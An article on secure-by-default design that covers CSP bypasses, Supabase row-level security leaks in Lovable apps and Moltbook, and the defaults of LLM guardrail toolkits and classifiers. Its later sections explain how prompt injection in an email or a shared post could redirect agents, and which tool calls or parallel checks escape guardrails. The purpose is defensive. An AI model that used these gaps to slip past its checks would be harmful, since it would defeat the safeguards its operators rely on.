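The strict policies are more worrying because the developers who wrote them had evidently tried to restrict scripts, yet half of the policies failed, mostly because of the hosts they listed. Some hosts offer data in a format called JSONP, which wraps the data in a call to a function that the requester names in the web address. For example, a shop might load a price list with `?callback=showPrice`. An attacker who can inject a script tag can request the same address with malicious code after `?callback=`. The host sends that code back, and the browser runs it because it came from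 a permitted host.

The host's owner has done nothing wrong and may not know about the shop's policy. Weichselbaum and colleagues found exploitable content on 14 of the 15 hosts that policies listed most often, though two of the 14 were exploitable only in combination with another unsafe keyword. Nine of the 15 belonged to Google, the researchers' employer. The median policy listed 12 hosts, and the researchers could bypass 94.8 per cent of policies of that length. To write a good list, the shop's developer would have had to inspect a dozen other companies' servers and keep inspecting them as they changed.

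### Marking scripts instead of judging hosts

The researchers recommended dropping the list of hosts and using nonces. In CSP, a nonce is a random value that the server generates afresh for every page it sends. The server puts the value in the policy and on each of its own script tags:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-r4nd0m' 'strict-dynamic'; object-src 'none'

<script nonce="r4nd0m" src="/menu.js"></script>
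```

The script in the review has no nonce, and its author can't guess one. The shop now only has to mark the scripts it put on the page itself, and it should know which those are, instead of judging whether another company's server is safe.

`'strict-dynamic'` covers scripts that load further scripts, as a payment company's script often does. With this setting, which Weichselbaum and colleagues proposed, the browser automatically permits any script that a marked script loads and ignores any list of hosts. If an attacker controls the text that a marked script uses to build the next script's address, `'strict-dynamic'` won't stop the attack, though a list of hosts might have. After going through hundreds of XSS bugs at Google, the researchers still expected nonces to stop a large majority of them.

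They had tried both approaches on Google Maps Activities, an application with 4 million monthly users. Its first policy, from February 2015, relied on a list. The team made five major changes to it that year to keep the application working, and the list grew to 15 long entries, at least one of which an attacker could still exploit. Because the scripts already had nonces, the team could switch to nonces and `'strict-dynamic'` without rewriting anything. By the time of the paper, the team had not needed to change the policy again.

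Most sites need more work before they can remove `'unsafe-inline'`, because developers often attach small pieces of script directly to buttons and other page elements and have to rewrite these first. Some of this code comes from third parties. *Web Execution Bundles* (2025) cites a study by Steffens and colleagues of how third-party content complicates CSP. The study found that 86 per cent of sites needed the keyword because scripts on their pages added such code as they ran.

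Builders can also get nonces wrong. Golinelli, Bonomi and Crispo (2023), in *The Nonce-nce of Web Security*, checked the 50,000 most popular sites and found nonces on 2,271. They requested each page twice, and 598 of those sites, about 26 per cent, sent the same supposedly random value both times. In some cases the site's own code was at fault, and in others a cache, a server that stores copies of pages to save time, had stored the nonce with the page. A cached nonce is harder to exploit, because the stored copy doesn't contain the attacker's script. The failure rate is still much better than 95 per cent, though the two studies tested for different mistakes.

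More sites now use CSP, but their script rules have improved slowly. According to the *Security* chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 web survey, 21.9 per cent of sites had a policy. Among policies with a rule for scripts, 92 per cent contained `'unsafe-inline'`, about 20 per cent used nonces and about 10 per cent used `'strict-dynamic'`. In the 2016 data, fewer than 1 per cent used nonces. The 92 per cent overstates the problem a little, because browsers ignore `'unsafe-inline'` in some policies, including those that combine a nonce with `'strict-dynamic'`.

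Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found `'unsafe-inline'` in a much lower share of policies in June 2026, 46.8 per cent of 170,057. This is probably mainly because Report URI counted every policy, including the many that don't mention scripts. It found `'strict-dynamic'` in only 1.6 per cent. Report URI sells tools for managing these policies, but its explanation for the slow progress is plausible. To remove `'unsafe-inline'`, a site's owner must know every inline script on every page, and a wrong guess breaks the site.

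CSP has a report-only mode for this difficulty. The browser blocks nothing and reports what it would have blocked, so the owner can correct the rule before enforcing it. A guardrail library could do the same with a refund limit, by recording for a week which refunds it would have stopped. The danger is that the builder never starts enforcing the limit. DMARC, a rule that tells mail services what to do with messages that forge a site's address, has a similar option, and Report URI found that 51.4 per cent of sites with a DMARC record were still only monitoring.

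### A rule for each row of a database

Supabase, a company that hosts databases for applications, leaves its customers a similar job. In the older design for web applications, the visitor's browser talks to a server, which queries the database and returns only what the visitor may see. With Supabase, the browser can query the database directly, using a key that anyone can find in the page's code. Albergotti (2025), in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck*, compares the older design to delivering people's mail, and the newer one to letting them into the post office and trying to stop them from taking their neighbours' letters.

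It is safe to publish the key only if the database itself decides what each visitor can see. Postgres, the database software that Supabase runs, can do this through a feature called row-level security. A table of orders has one row per order, and a rule for it might read:

```
create policy "Customers read their own orders"
on orders for select
to authenticated
using ( (select auth.uid()) = user_id );
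```

`select` means reading, and `authenticated` means visitors who have signed in. The last line compares the visitor's identity with the customer number stored in the row. Supabase's *Row Level Security* explains that Postgres in effect adds that condition to every query, so a customer who asks for all the orders gets only their own. The shop needs separate rules for adding, changing and deleting orders.

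If the shop turns row-level security on and writes no rules, the public key gives no access to the table's rows, as Saltzer and Schroeder would have wanted. But the feature is off by default in new Postgres tables. Supabase also used to grant every visitor, signed in or not, permission to read, add, change and delete rows in each new table, so anyone with the public key could do all of this if row-level security was off. In a January security review, Supabase (2026) reported that it now turned the feature on for tables created in its dashboard, the website where customers manage their databases. Programs that created tables still had to turn it on themselves.

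### Apps built with Lovable

Lovable, a Swedish company, sells a tool that builds a website from a description in ordinary language and makes it easy to connect the site to a Supabase database. On 20 March 2025 Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, was examining Linkable, a site built with the tool. He edited one of the requests his browser was sending to the database and got the email addresses of about 500 users.

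*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (Palmer, 2025) describes how Palmer and his colleague Kody Low tested 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. Their script opened each homepage, recorded its requests to outside services, and altered them to ask for all the data. This worked on 170 projects, or 10.3 per cent, through 303 different addresses. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and secret keys for paid services. Because the script never logged in or went past the homepage, it would have missed other exposures on the same sites. The showcase isn't a random sample of Lovable's apps, though, and the count was made by a competitor. But on 14 April an engineer who had independently found the problem posted that he had collected home addresses, personal debts and secret keys from several sites in 47 minutes.

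When Palmer first reported the problem on X, Lovable told him there was no issue. On 24 April, Lovable released a security scan that, according to Palmer, checked only whether a row rule existed, not whether it was right. A month later he tried Linkable again. The database now restricted signed-in users, but when he deleted the sign-in token from his request, it treated him as an anonymous visitor and let him read everything. He could also add a record marked "paid" without paying.

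Palmer published his findings on 29 May, and the flaw received an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a copy of the entry kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and notes that Lovable disputes the entry. Lovable argued that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, told Albergotti, "We can't expect novice developers to audit low-level security configs." Supabase said in its January review that it secures the platform and each customer secures the application.

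Lovable weakened its case for refusing responsibility for its customers' apps when it told users in April that a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", even if they knew nothing about security. It had also advised a human security review for sensitive data. Albergotti thought such a company could reasonably refuse that responsibility, but not while making that promise.

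Three parties could have prevented the exposures, and the people whose addresses leaked were not among them. Supabase could have kept new tables closed. Lovable's software wrote the code that used the tables and had the customer's description of the app's purpose. The customer knew best who should see the data, but quite possibly did not know that row rules existed. Leaving a judgment to the integrator makes sense when the integrator knows more than the library's author, as Lovable's customers did about their own apps. But they needed somebody to ask them in terms they understood, such as "Who may read the list of orders?"

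Lovable's competitors had trouble too. In May 2026 the security firm Red Access told Axios that it had found 380,000 publicly accessible items built with tools from Lovable, Replit and two other companies (*AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data*, 2026). Many were presumably meant to be public, but about 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in January 2026. Its founder had written publicly, "I didn't write a single line of code." Researchers at the security company Wiz browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found its Supabase key in the page's code. Supabase applications normally expose this key, but Moltbook had no row-level security to limit what someone with the key could read. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, anyone could read 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email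 addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys for other companies' services.

Anyone could also edit posts. Thousands of agents read those posts, so an attacker could have planted prompt injections for all of them at once. A guardrail inside one agent could not have secured the database that supplied the text.

Moltbook closed the security holes about three hours after Wiz first made contact. Wiz traced the exposure to a single configuration setting, but the repair took four rounds of fixes. The first two protected seven tables. Wiz then found that it could still change posts. After Moltbook fixed that, Wiz found more open tables, including one with 29,631 email addresses. Each table needed its own protection, and people working quickly at one in the morning had missed some.

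Supabase was already trying to warn its customers. Its January review lists warning labels on unprotected tables, email alerts and weekly summaries of security problems. Wiz does not mention whether Moltbook's founder received any of these, but if he did, they were not enough.

### Wrong rules and missing rules

A program can find a missing rule without knowing anything about the application, by checking whether row-level security is on, but recognising a wrong rule usually requires knowing what the builder intended. The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* describes an education app that blocked signed-in users and gave anonymous visitors full access. The app exposed 18,697 user records. A scan that checked only whether access logic existed would have passed it.

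Other mistakes are harder to see because the rule looks right and works correctly for everyone who doesn't try to cheat. Suppose the shop lets managers read all orders, and its rule looks up the visitor's job title in their profile. Supabase's guide warns that users can edit one of the two profile fields that a rule can consult. If the rule uses that field, any customer can change their title to manager and read every order.

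A wrong rule can also be worse than none, because its owner stops worrying. Palmer made this complaint about Lovable's scan, which could approve a database that was still open. The same applies to a shop that records CSP as done when its policy contains `'unsafe-inline'`. A program can at least spot the CSP mistake, because that keyword is dangerous on nearly any site.

The best remedy for wrong rules is to test them. Supabase now tells builders to write a test for every protected table. The test tries to read, add, change and delete rows as a signed-out visitor, as the row's owner and as a signed-in stranger. When a stranger tries to change a row that the rule hides, Postgres changes nothing but reports no error, so the test must check the row afterwards as well as any error messages. A guardrail library could supply tests of this kind even where it supplies no policy, because a shop owner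 who can't write a refund rule can probably still say what should happen when an email asks for a $900 refund to a different card.

### Closing new tables by default

On 28 April, three months after the Moltbook exposure, Supabase (2026) announced that new tables would no longer be reachable from the browser until somebody explicitly granted access. This would become the default for new projects from 30 May and apply to existing projects on 30 October, though tables already in use would stay open. In its guide, Supabase tells builders to revoke any old grants that remain in their projects.

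The company explained that when it launched, a person reviewed each new table and turned on row-level security, and the open default was convenient for that person. By 2026, coding agents and scripts were also creating tables, often with nobody checking. The default had not changed, although the people it was designed for now made up a smaller share of users.

If an application requests a table without a grant, the error message now includes a command to fix it, such as `GRANT SELECT ON public.your_table TO anon`. Supabase wants coding agents to use this message to correct themselves. But `anon` stands for visitors who have not signed in, and the new default does not turn on row-level security. An agent that runs only the suggested command on an unprotected table will make the table readable by everyone again. In the cryptography experiment, participants copied whatever code the first search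 results contained, and an error message makes an example even more prominent. Supabase does better in its announcement by putting the grant, the row-level security switch and a sample row rule in one block and telling builders to treat them as a unit.

### Amazon S3 and the limits of a closed default

Amazon S3 stores files in containers called buckets. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has always made new buckets private by default, so a bucket was public only if somebody had opened it (AWS, 2022). In 2018 AWS added Block Public Access, a setting that keeps a bucket private even if its owner writes a rule that would open it. AWS's *Advanced Notice* (2022) announced that the setting would be on for every new bucket from April 2023, and AWS (2023) confirmed at the end of that month that the change had reached all regions. Existing buckets stayed as they were, and owners who want a public bucket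 can still turn the setting off.

Buckets created in Amazon's web console have had the lock on by default since 2018, but AWS took more than four years to do the same for buckets created by programs. Supabase's dashboard had a similar gap. A guardrail library would repeat the mistake if its setup wizard added a refund limit but agents configured in code started without one. The default belongs in the code that handles refunds, so that it applies however the agent is set up.

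The 2023 S3 change is a good example of a closed default, but there seems to be no published measurement of how many buckets leaked before and after it, so it is poor evidence that closed defaults work. Report URI's survey has somewhat better evidence that defaults spread. By June 2026, 44 per cent of the sites it reached could use encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which Report URI attributes to Cloudflare and Google turning it on for their customers. This encryption requires no work from site owners, and visitors don't notice it. But a default that blocked inline scripts would break sites, and their owners would turn it off.

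Amazon could close every new bucket without getting in most customers' way because, as Help Net Security's *Amazon S3 to apply security best practices for all new buckets* notes, most uses of S3 need no public access. But a closed Supabase table is useless to an app that reads it from the browser, so the builder will have to open it almost at once, and the default will mainly protect tables that the builder forgot. Similarly, a refund tool that refuses every call prevents the shop from issuing unlimited refunds by accident, but the shop installed the agent to issue refunds, so somebody will have to write a limit on the first day.

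## What guardrail toolkits do when nobody has set a policy

Supabase now blocks access to new tables until somebody grants it, but the guardrail toolkits from NVIDIA, Guardrails AI, OpenAI and Pydantic all run no checks until somebody configures them. If the online shop installs any of them without configuring it, the $140 refund goes through unchecked, and so would a $900 refund to a stranger's card.

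The toolkits differ in what they offer a developer who does configure something. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails contains ready-made checks, called rails, and the developer lists the ones to run in a configuration file. Guardrails AI, a company whose toolkit has the same name, has an online catalogue from which developers install checks, called validators, one at a time. OpenAI publishes two packages. In the Agents SDK, a kit for building agents, the developer writes each check as a function. OpenAI Guardrails adds ready-made checks, including for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules. Pydantic AI is also a kit for building agents. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes where developers can attach functions, and a few supplied functions that find keys and personal data.

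| Question | NeMo Guardrails | Guardrails AI | OpenAI Agents SDK with OpenAI Guardrails | Pydantic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it check with no configuration? | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Which detectors come with it? | Harmful content, jailbreaks, personal data, malicious code, false claims; some thresholds preset | A catalogue of validators to install one by one | Harmful content, jailbreaks, personal data, web addresses, false claims, off-topic prompts | API keys, personal data, banned keywords |
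| What happens on a match? | The rail blocks the text or masks part of it | An error stops the program | An error stops the program; a bad tool call fails and the agent continues | The integrator's function decides |
| What if a check breaks? | Streamed replies fail closed since version 0.24; other cases vary | Its error guide doesn't cover this | Ready-made checks fail open | The run stops |
| Can it check tool calls? | Yes, but the lists of tool checks start empty | Only if the application passes it the text | Yes, for functions the integrator wrote | Yes, except for tools that run elsewhere |
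| When do the checks run? | Before the user sees the reply, unless the application streams it | When the application calls them | Input checks run beside the agent, output checks after it | Before the model or the tool runs, and again on the results |

### What NVIDIA chose and what it left blank

A NeMo Guardrails configuration file has separate lists of input and output rails. NVIDIA's *Configuration YAML Schema Reference* shows both as empty by default. *NeMo Guardrails*, NVIDIA's introduction to the project's code, explains that without any rails, the library essentially forwards each request to the model.

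NVIDIA also runs the checks as a service on its NeMo platform. NVIDIA's *Default Guardrail Configurations* lists three ready-written configurations, two of which are template policies. The first, `content-safety`, sends prompts and replies to a separate classifier and blocks unsafe ones. With the second, `self-check`, the application's own model judges whether the user's message breaks a general policy, and nothing checks the reply. The third, `default`, applies no safety checks. According to another edition of the same document, the service uses `default` whenever a request doesn't name a configuration, unless the operator has changed that setting.

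NVIDIA recommends `default` for development and comparisons, which are sensible uses for a configuration without checks. But a colleague who finds the name `default` in the shop's settings could easily take it for NVIDIA's recommended level of protection. Calling it `no-checks` would have no downside for NVIDIA, and reviewers could search for the name, as they can with `hazmat` in pyca/cryptography.

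Some of a rail's settings have default values when the integrator adds it. The personal-data rail counts any score of 0.2 or higher as a match, but its list of data types is empty, so it finds no card numbers or phone numbers until the integrator lists those types. If the score were an accurate probability, a cut-off of 0.2 would suit an application where a miss is four times as harmful as a false block. An example in the same reference uses 0.5 for toxic language, which would suit an application where the two mistakes are equally harmful. A shop that hasn't measured the harm from each mistake may not know which cut-off suits it.

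One jailbreak detector has cut-offs of 89.79 and 1845.65 for measures based on perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts a text poorly, as with the gibberish in some jailbreaks. Hardly any integrator could choose better numbers, because the right values depend on how the detector works. The list of data types, however, depends on what the shop handles. NVIDIA supplies the cut-offs and leaves the list to the integrator, much as Go's developers divided the work on cipher suites.

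### A customer's API key in the agent's reply

An API key is a password that one program uses to log in to another. Suppose a business customer writes to the shop about the broken coffee machine and accidentally pastes in a key for another company's service. The agent refunds the $140, then quotes the key in its reply to the clerk, who shouldn't have it.

If the shop uses Pydantic AI, the clerk sees the key by default. If the developer has attached the supplied function `redact_secrets` to the agent's output, the clerk sees the same reply with a label such as `[redacted:aws_access_key]` in place of the key. Pydantic redacts the key rather than blocking the reply because the agent has still done its work, and "blocking would lose it while leaving the key in the history".

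Blocking the reply could also cost the shop money. The agent writes its reply after the refund has gone through, so a clerk who sees only an error may think the refund failed and request it again.

By the time the reply is redacted, the model has already received the key, because the agent read the customer's email through a tool. Checking the clerk's instruction wouldn't have caught the key, since Pydantic AI's input guardrail examines only the user's prompt. To keep the key from the model, the developer also has to attach the redactor to the mailbox tool's results.

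According to *Secrets Present*, Guardrails AI's validator for the same job compares text with common patterns for keys. When it finds a match, it reports a failure and returns a cleaned version. The `on_fail` setting determines what the application does next. If the developer chooses `on_fail="fix"`, the clerk would get the cleaned version, much as with Pydantic AI. Since version 0.6, the default has been to raise an exception, an error that stops the program unless its developer has written code to handle it. Before that, the default was `noop`, which records the failure and returns the text unchanged.

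| Check on the reply | What the clerk receives |
|---|---|
| None, with any of the toolkits | The reply, including the key |
| Pydantic AI with `redact_secrets` | The reply, with a label in place of the key |
| Guardrails AI before 0.6, `on_fail` not set | The reply, including the key |
| Guardrails AI since 0.6, `on_fail` not set | An error, or whatever the developer wrote to handle one |
| Guardrails AI with `on_fail="fix"` | The cleaned reply |
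| OpenAI Guardrails with the example configuration from its quickstart | The reply, including the key |

The last row is there because developers copy examples. In OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the sample configuration checks outputs for email addresses and phone numbers only.

OpenAI also has sample code for keys in *Guardrails*, its guide to checks in the Agents SDK. A function named `redactOutput` searches a tool's result for the characters `sk-`, which begin many API keys. If it finds them, it replaces the entire result with "Output contained sensitive data." instead of redacting only the key. Attached to the mailbox tool, it would hide the whole complaint from the agent. It would also hide a harmless email that mentioned a "risk-free trial", because "risk-free" contains `sk-`. Pydantic's equivalent sample requires `sk-` at the start of a word and at least 20 more characters after it.

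Better patterns also miss some secrets. The secret part of an Amazon cloud login is 40 characters long and has no distinctive prefix, so a pattern for it would also match a lot of ordinary encoded data. Pydantic therefore leaves it out of the default set and explains how to add a pattern that looks for the setting's name next to the secret. The default set also omits keys that the shop issues itself, because only the shop knows their format.

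A key or other sensitive text that a guardrail blocks can still end up in the application's logs. In an example from Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions*, a personal-data check raises an exception whose message repeats the blocked text in full, including the person's name and email address. If the application logs its errors, it logs that text too. Pydantic AI keeps a trace of each redaction but never records the value it removed.

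### Why Guardrails AI changed its default

When Guardrails AI used `noop`, developers had to set `on_fail` themselves or inspect the result to find out whether a check had failed. In the migration guide for version 0.6, the maintainers say they dropped `noop` because newcomers found this hard to follow and were unsure whether their validators worked.

The how-to guide's `noop` example runs a personal-data check on a sentence containing a name and an email address. The check fails, but the sentence comes out unchanged and the sample program prints "guarded just fine".

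A comment in that example still gives `noop` as the default, which contradicts the migration guide. Developers who omit `on_fail` because of the comment, wanting only to record failures, will get exceptions on a current version. It is safest to set `on_fail` explicitly every time. `noop` is still useful for a trial week, like CSP's report-only mode.

In the same release, the maintainers also stopped the library from automatically adding formatting instructions to developers' prompts. Earlier versions sometimes did this, which confused developers who hadn't asked for it. Both changes bring the library closer to what developers asked for. A developer who installs a validator has asked for a check, so silently ignoring the result defeats the purpose, whereas nobody had asked the library to edit the prompt.

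Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* recommends exceptions for complicated applications because the developer's code can respond differently depending on which check failed. This is rather like requiring the developer to choose a response, except that the developer may not face the choice until much later. If the exception is unhandled, the program halts the first time an agent quotes a key, possibly months after launch and while a clerk is waiting for an answer.

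Other libraries have different defaults. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, OpenAI Guardrails raises an exception by default, which developers can switch off with `suppress_tripwire=True`. The security company Mend publishes a library with a very similar interface and the opposite default. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, a match only returns a result, and developers must set `suppress_enforcement=False` to get an exception. If the shop moved its code from OpenAI's library to Mend's and kept the old error handling, that handling would never run.

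### Results that code can misread

An integrator who writes a check also has to report its result in the form the toolkit requires. In Pydantic AI, a function can return `True` to allow the text and `False` to block it. But Python treats any non-empty text as true, so if the shop's function returns a classifier's answer of `unsafe`, Pydantic AI lets the text through. It now warns when this happens, and Pydantic plans to make it an error in a future release.

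NVIDIA has already made a similar change to NeMo Guardrails. Earlier versions could translate a rail's true-or-false answer or numerical score into a decision. The *Release Notes* for version 0.24 list the removal of this feature, and a rail's code must now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text. NVIDIA found it safer to reject an ambiguous value than to guess what it meant, as curl's developers did with the value 1.

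OpenAI's guide to the Agents SDK also contains a reversed check. Its sample input guardrail is supposed to stop a customer support agent from doing people's maths homework, but it trips when the message is *not* maths homework, so it would let homework through and block customers' real questions. The sample then sends the guardrail an equation to solve. The guardrail would not trip, so the sample would print "Guardrail didn't trip - this is unexpected". A newer OpenAI guide has the condition the right way round.

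The slip is easy to make, and running the sample once would probably reveal it. The mechanism works, but a one-word mistake, `false` instead of `true`, reverses the policy. A shop that tested its guardrail only with homework might conclude that the toolkit was broken, while a shop that never tested it would start turning away customers.

### When a check breaks

OpenAI Guardrails fails open by default. If a check breaks, the library reports that the check found nothing, as it does for a harmless message. OpenAI's quickstart gives an invalid model name as an example of what can break a check. Developers can set `raise_guardrail_errors=True` to get an exception instead.

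Failing open during a short outage is arguably reasonable, at least for a check on the tone of replies. But a wrong model name stays wrong until somebody corrects it, and until then every request passes and the application appears to work. A library could stop at start-up when a check names a model that doesn't exist, before any customer is affected, and still let the integrator decide what happens when a real model stops responding.

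OpenAI's advice is stricter for higher-stakes work. It tells developers of agents that do authorised cybersecurity work to fail closed if a review times out or the reviewer becomes unavailable. It also warns them that applications built with the Agents SDK don't inherit the automatic review in Codex, its coding agent, so they have to add their own.

NVIDIA treated several cases of failing open as bugs to fix. Until version 0.24, NeMo Guardrails could count a content-safety check as successful when it couldn't read the classifier's answer. The server could also return a pass when the requested rails couldn't run on the messages it received. Both cases now produce an error. In the same version, NVIDIA made output rails on streamed text fail closed when a rail's code fails, at least in the newer of the library's two engines. Integrators can still choose whether checks by some outside services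 fail open. Cisco's check, for example, has a `fail_open` setting, which NVIDIA's reference shows as `false`.

In Pydantic AI, an exception inside a check normally stops the run. But if the shop runs its agent on Temporal, a system that restarts long-running programs after a crash, Temporal retries the check after most kinds of error, by default without limit. The refund doesn't go through unchecked, but the clerk may wait a long time to learn that anything is wrong.

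### Checks that run beside the agent

Classifiers can be noticeably slow, so OpenAI's Agents SDK hides the delay by default, starting input checks at the same time as the agent. OpenAI acknowledges that the agent may already have used tools by the time a check flags the input. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to issue a refund and pastes in the customer's email, which contains an injected line about a different card. If the check takes two seconds to find that line and the agent issues the refund after one, the check is too late to stop it. Setting `runInParallel` to `false` makes the agent wait for the check to finish.

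By default, Pydantic AI finishes the check before it starts the model. In its parallel mode, the model may start while the check is running, but no tool runs until the check has finished. If the check blocks the message, the shop has paid for some text that nobody will read, but no tool has moved any money.

An integrator who chooses the parallel mode in the Agents SDK has to weigh speed against the risk of an unchecked refund. The decision is much easier in Pydantic AI, where the downside is a slightly larger bill. A library's author can make an integrator's wrong choice less harmful by designing the mechanism well.

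Some checks, such as comparing a refund with a $100 limit, are so quick that running them in parallel gains nothing. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit checks each tool call against a written policy before the call runs, which takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Streaming, which means showing a reply piece by piece while the model is still writing it, causes a similar timing problem for output checks. By default, NeMo Guardrails generates and checks the whole reply before returning it, according to an NVIDIA blog post. An integrator can turn streaming on to shorten the wait, but a second setting, `stream_first`, defaults to `true` and sends text to the user before the output rails have checked it. NVIDIA's complete example configuration file turns streaming on without setting `stream_first`. A shop that copies the example will therefore show the clerk the key before checking the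 text.

Pydantic AI's ordinary output check has the same weakness with streamed text, and Pydantic tells developers to avoid streaming when all output must be checked before it is sent. It also supplies a separate guardrail that holds back each part of the reply until that part is complete and has passed the check. With this guardrail, the user waits longer for the first words, which removes some of the benefit of streaming.

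### Tool calls that bypass the checks

All the agent toolkits can check a tool call before it runs, but each misses some calls. In the Agents SDK, tool guardrails apply to functions that the integrator has turned into tools. They don't apply to OpenAI's built-in tools for running shell commands, editing files or operating a computer, which can do more damage than most functions a shop would write. Handing a conversation from one agent to another also bypasses them, according to OpenAI's Python documentation. In Pydantic AI, the checks miss tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as web search, and calls that the toolkit passes back to the application to carry out.

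The ready-made checks cover less than the mechanism allows. When an integrator uses OpenAI Guardrails with an agent, the library applies its prompt-injection check around each tool call but runs all the others, including the one for personal data, only on the agent's first input and final output. If the shop's agent emails a customer through a tool, the personal-data check doesn't examine the message. OpenAI advises developers not to rely only on checks at the start and end, and to put validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

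Toolkits also use "input" and "output" differently when naming tool checks. In the Agents SDK, an "input" tool guardrail runs before the tool and checks the details the model has supplied. NVIDIA names its tool rails from the model's side, so its `tool_output` list is for checking a call the model has produced, and its `tool_input` list is for checking the result on its way back. A developer who knows one toolkit and starts using the other could end up checking the refund limit after the payment instead of before it.

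Pydantic AI's tool guardrail covers every tool unless the developer lists particular ones, so a tool that the shop adds next month is covered too. Listing tools brings back the risk of a typo. If the developer writes `isue_refund`, no tool matches, and the real refund tool runs without its check. Pydantic AI warns about unmatched names, but only after a successful run has ended, when the agent may already have paid out the first refund. The warning comes this late because some tools become available partway through a run.

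### The case for starting empty

The best argument for starting with no checks turned on is that the toolkit's author doesn't know what the application is for. Pydantic AI's email detector matches anything shaped like an email address, including `git@github.com`, which appears in a command for copying code from GitHub. Masking email addresses is usually harmless in a shop's application, but in a coding agent it would break that command, and Pydantic advises developers of such agents to leave email addresses out of the check. Even hiding API keys isn't right for everyone, since a company may run an agent whose job is to issue them.

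Pydantic also left out two checks that a community package, pydantic-ai-shields, includes. One prevents the model from refusing a request. Pydantic considers this "a policy on what an agent may say rather than a check on data", so it leaves the check to others. The other looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Pydantic objects to the quality of this check, which misses attacks worded differently or written in another language and can flag text that merely quotes an attack.

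Turning on safety checks by default also has practical obstacles. NVIDIA's `content-safety` configuration depends on a separate classifier model, which someone has to deploy and pay for. If NVIDIA turned the configuration on for everyone, requests would fail or go unchecked wherever that model was missing.

Companies also have a legal interest in leaving decisions to their users. A disclaimer on the front page of OpenAI's ready-made package, *Guardrails*, makes developers responsible for safeguards against storing or misusing prohibited content and for complying with data protection law. This protects OpenAI, but it is little reason to choose any particular default.

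### When installation looks like protection

The case against starting with no checks is that people assume a toolkit is working once it is installed. Guardrails AI's migration guide is the best evidence for this, because its maintainers had to change a default after users couldn't tell whether their checks were working. Those users had chosen a validator, and someone who has installed only the toolkit has even less to go on, since an agent with no checks looks the same from outside as one whose checks find nothing. There seems to be no published count of how many applications run without checks, so it's hard to say how common the mistake is.

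The companies' own promises make it more likely that nobody will set a policy. OpenAI's guide for businesses, *Building Governed AI Agents* (2026), offers to show how any team can "pip install instant compliance". (`pip install` installs a Python package.) In context, the promise is more reasonable than it sounds, because a central team writes the company's policy and puts it in a package for other teams to install. The guide also tells companies to measure how well their checks perform. But a busy developer who remembers only the slogan may install the toolkit without the policy.

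A company-wide package suits a firm that has people to write one. They know the business, which NVIDIA and OpenAI don't, and they can think about refunds or personal data more carefully than each application's developer would at the end of a project. The package can still be wrong for an unusual application, as Hydra's designers found with policies that worked well on average. A firm with one developer gets no benefit from it, because the central team and the integrator are the same person.

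A toolkit could show that shop more of what is missing without choosing any policy. It has lists of the agent's tools and of the checks, so it could report at start-up that no check covers `issue_refund`. Pydantic AI already makes a similar comparison to find misspelled tool names. It also requires developers to supply a function when they add an input or output guardrail, so they can't add an empty one by accident. Its tool guardrail doesn't require a function, so a developer can attach an empty one to the agent that checks nothing.

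## Content classifiers with built-in rules and with rules supplied by the developer

A developer who wants one of these toolkits to catch harmful content usually has to connect it to a classifier, which may come with a built-in definition of harm. Meta and OpenAI both supply classifiers with a ready-made list of harms. In October 2025, OpenAI also released one that has no list and applies whatever policy the developer writes. Google and Microsoft host models for customers and let them adjust some filters but not others.

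### How a classifier reaches a verdict

Llama Guard 4, Meta's classifier, is a language model. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the application sends it a prompt containing a list of harm categories, the conversation so far and an instruction to assess only the last message. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the categories the message falls under. If a customer asks the online shop's chatbot how to get a refund for a coffee machine they never bought, the output should be "unsafe" and "S2", the code for non-violent crimes, which Meta describes as including fraud. The shop's own code then has to decide whether to block the message.

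OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service, gives more detailed results. For each of the 13 categories listed in OpenAI's *Moderation*, it returns a score between 0 and 1 and a true-or-false flag. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which triggers the flag, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which doesn't. Developers can ignore the flags and choose their own cut-offs, but OpenAI warns that these may need recalibrating as it continues to upgrade the underlying model.

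Seven of the 13 categories, including hate and sexual content involving minors, work only on text. When a developer sends only an image, the service returns 0 for these categories without checking the image for them. A separate field lists the kinds of input that each score covers, but developers who don't read it could take the 0 to mean that the image is safe.

Makers usually train classifiers with built-in rules on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe under a written policy. As OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains, the classifier never receives the policy and has to infer it from the labels. To change the policy, the maker has to retrain the classifier. Llama Guard is somewhat more flexible, because developers can reword or remove the categories in its prompt.

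### A list of harms from the maker

A company that builds rules into a classifier can do expensive work for everyone who uses it, such as producing training data that a shop could hardly produce itself. OpenAI reported that adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model raised its average score for detecting hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and somewhat reduced bias.

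Almost no integrator would want to permit some of the content covered by Llama Guard's 14 categories, such as child sexual exploitation and chemical weapons. The "Specialized Advice" category, which covers financial, medical and legal advice, is more debatable. A shop may want its chatbot to avoid such advice, but a law firm's assistant can't do much without discussing the law. The firm's developer can delete the category from the prompt if they notice it.

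Meta has also published more than one version of the list. In its documentation, "Sexual Content" includes depictions of nude adults, but in the model card, which NVIDIA reproduces, the category covers only "Responses that contain erotica". A museum's catalogue of nudes could fall under the first definition but not the second.

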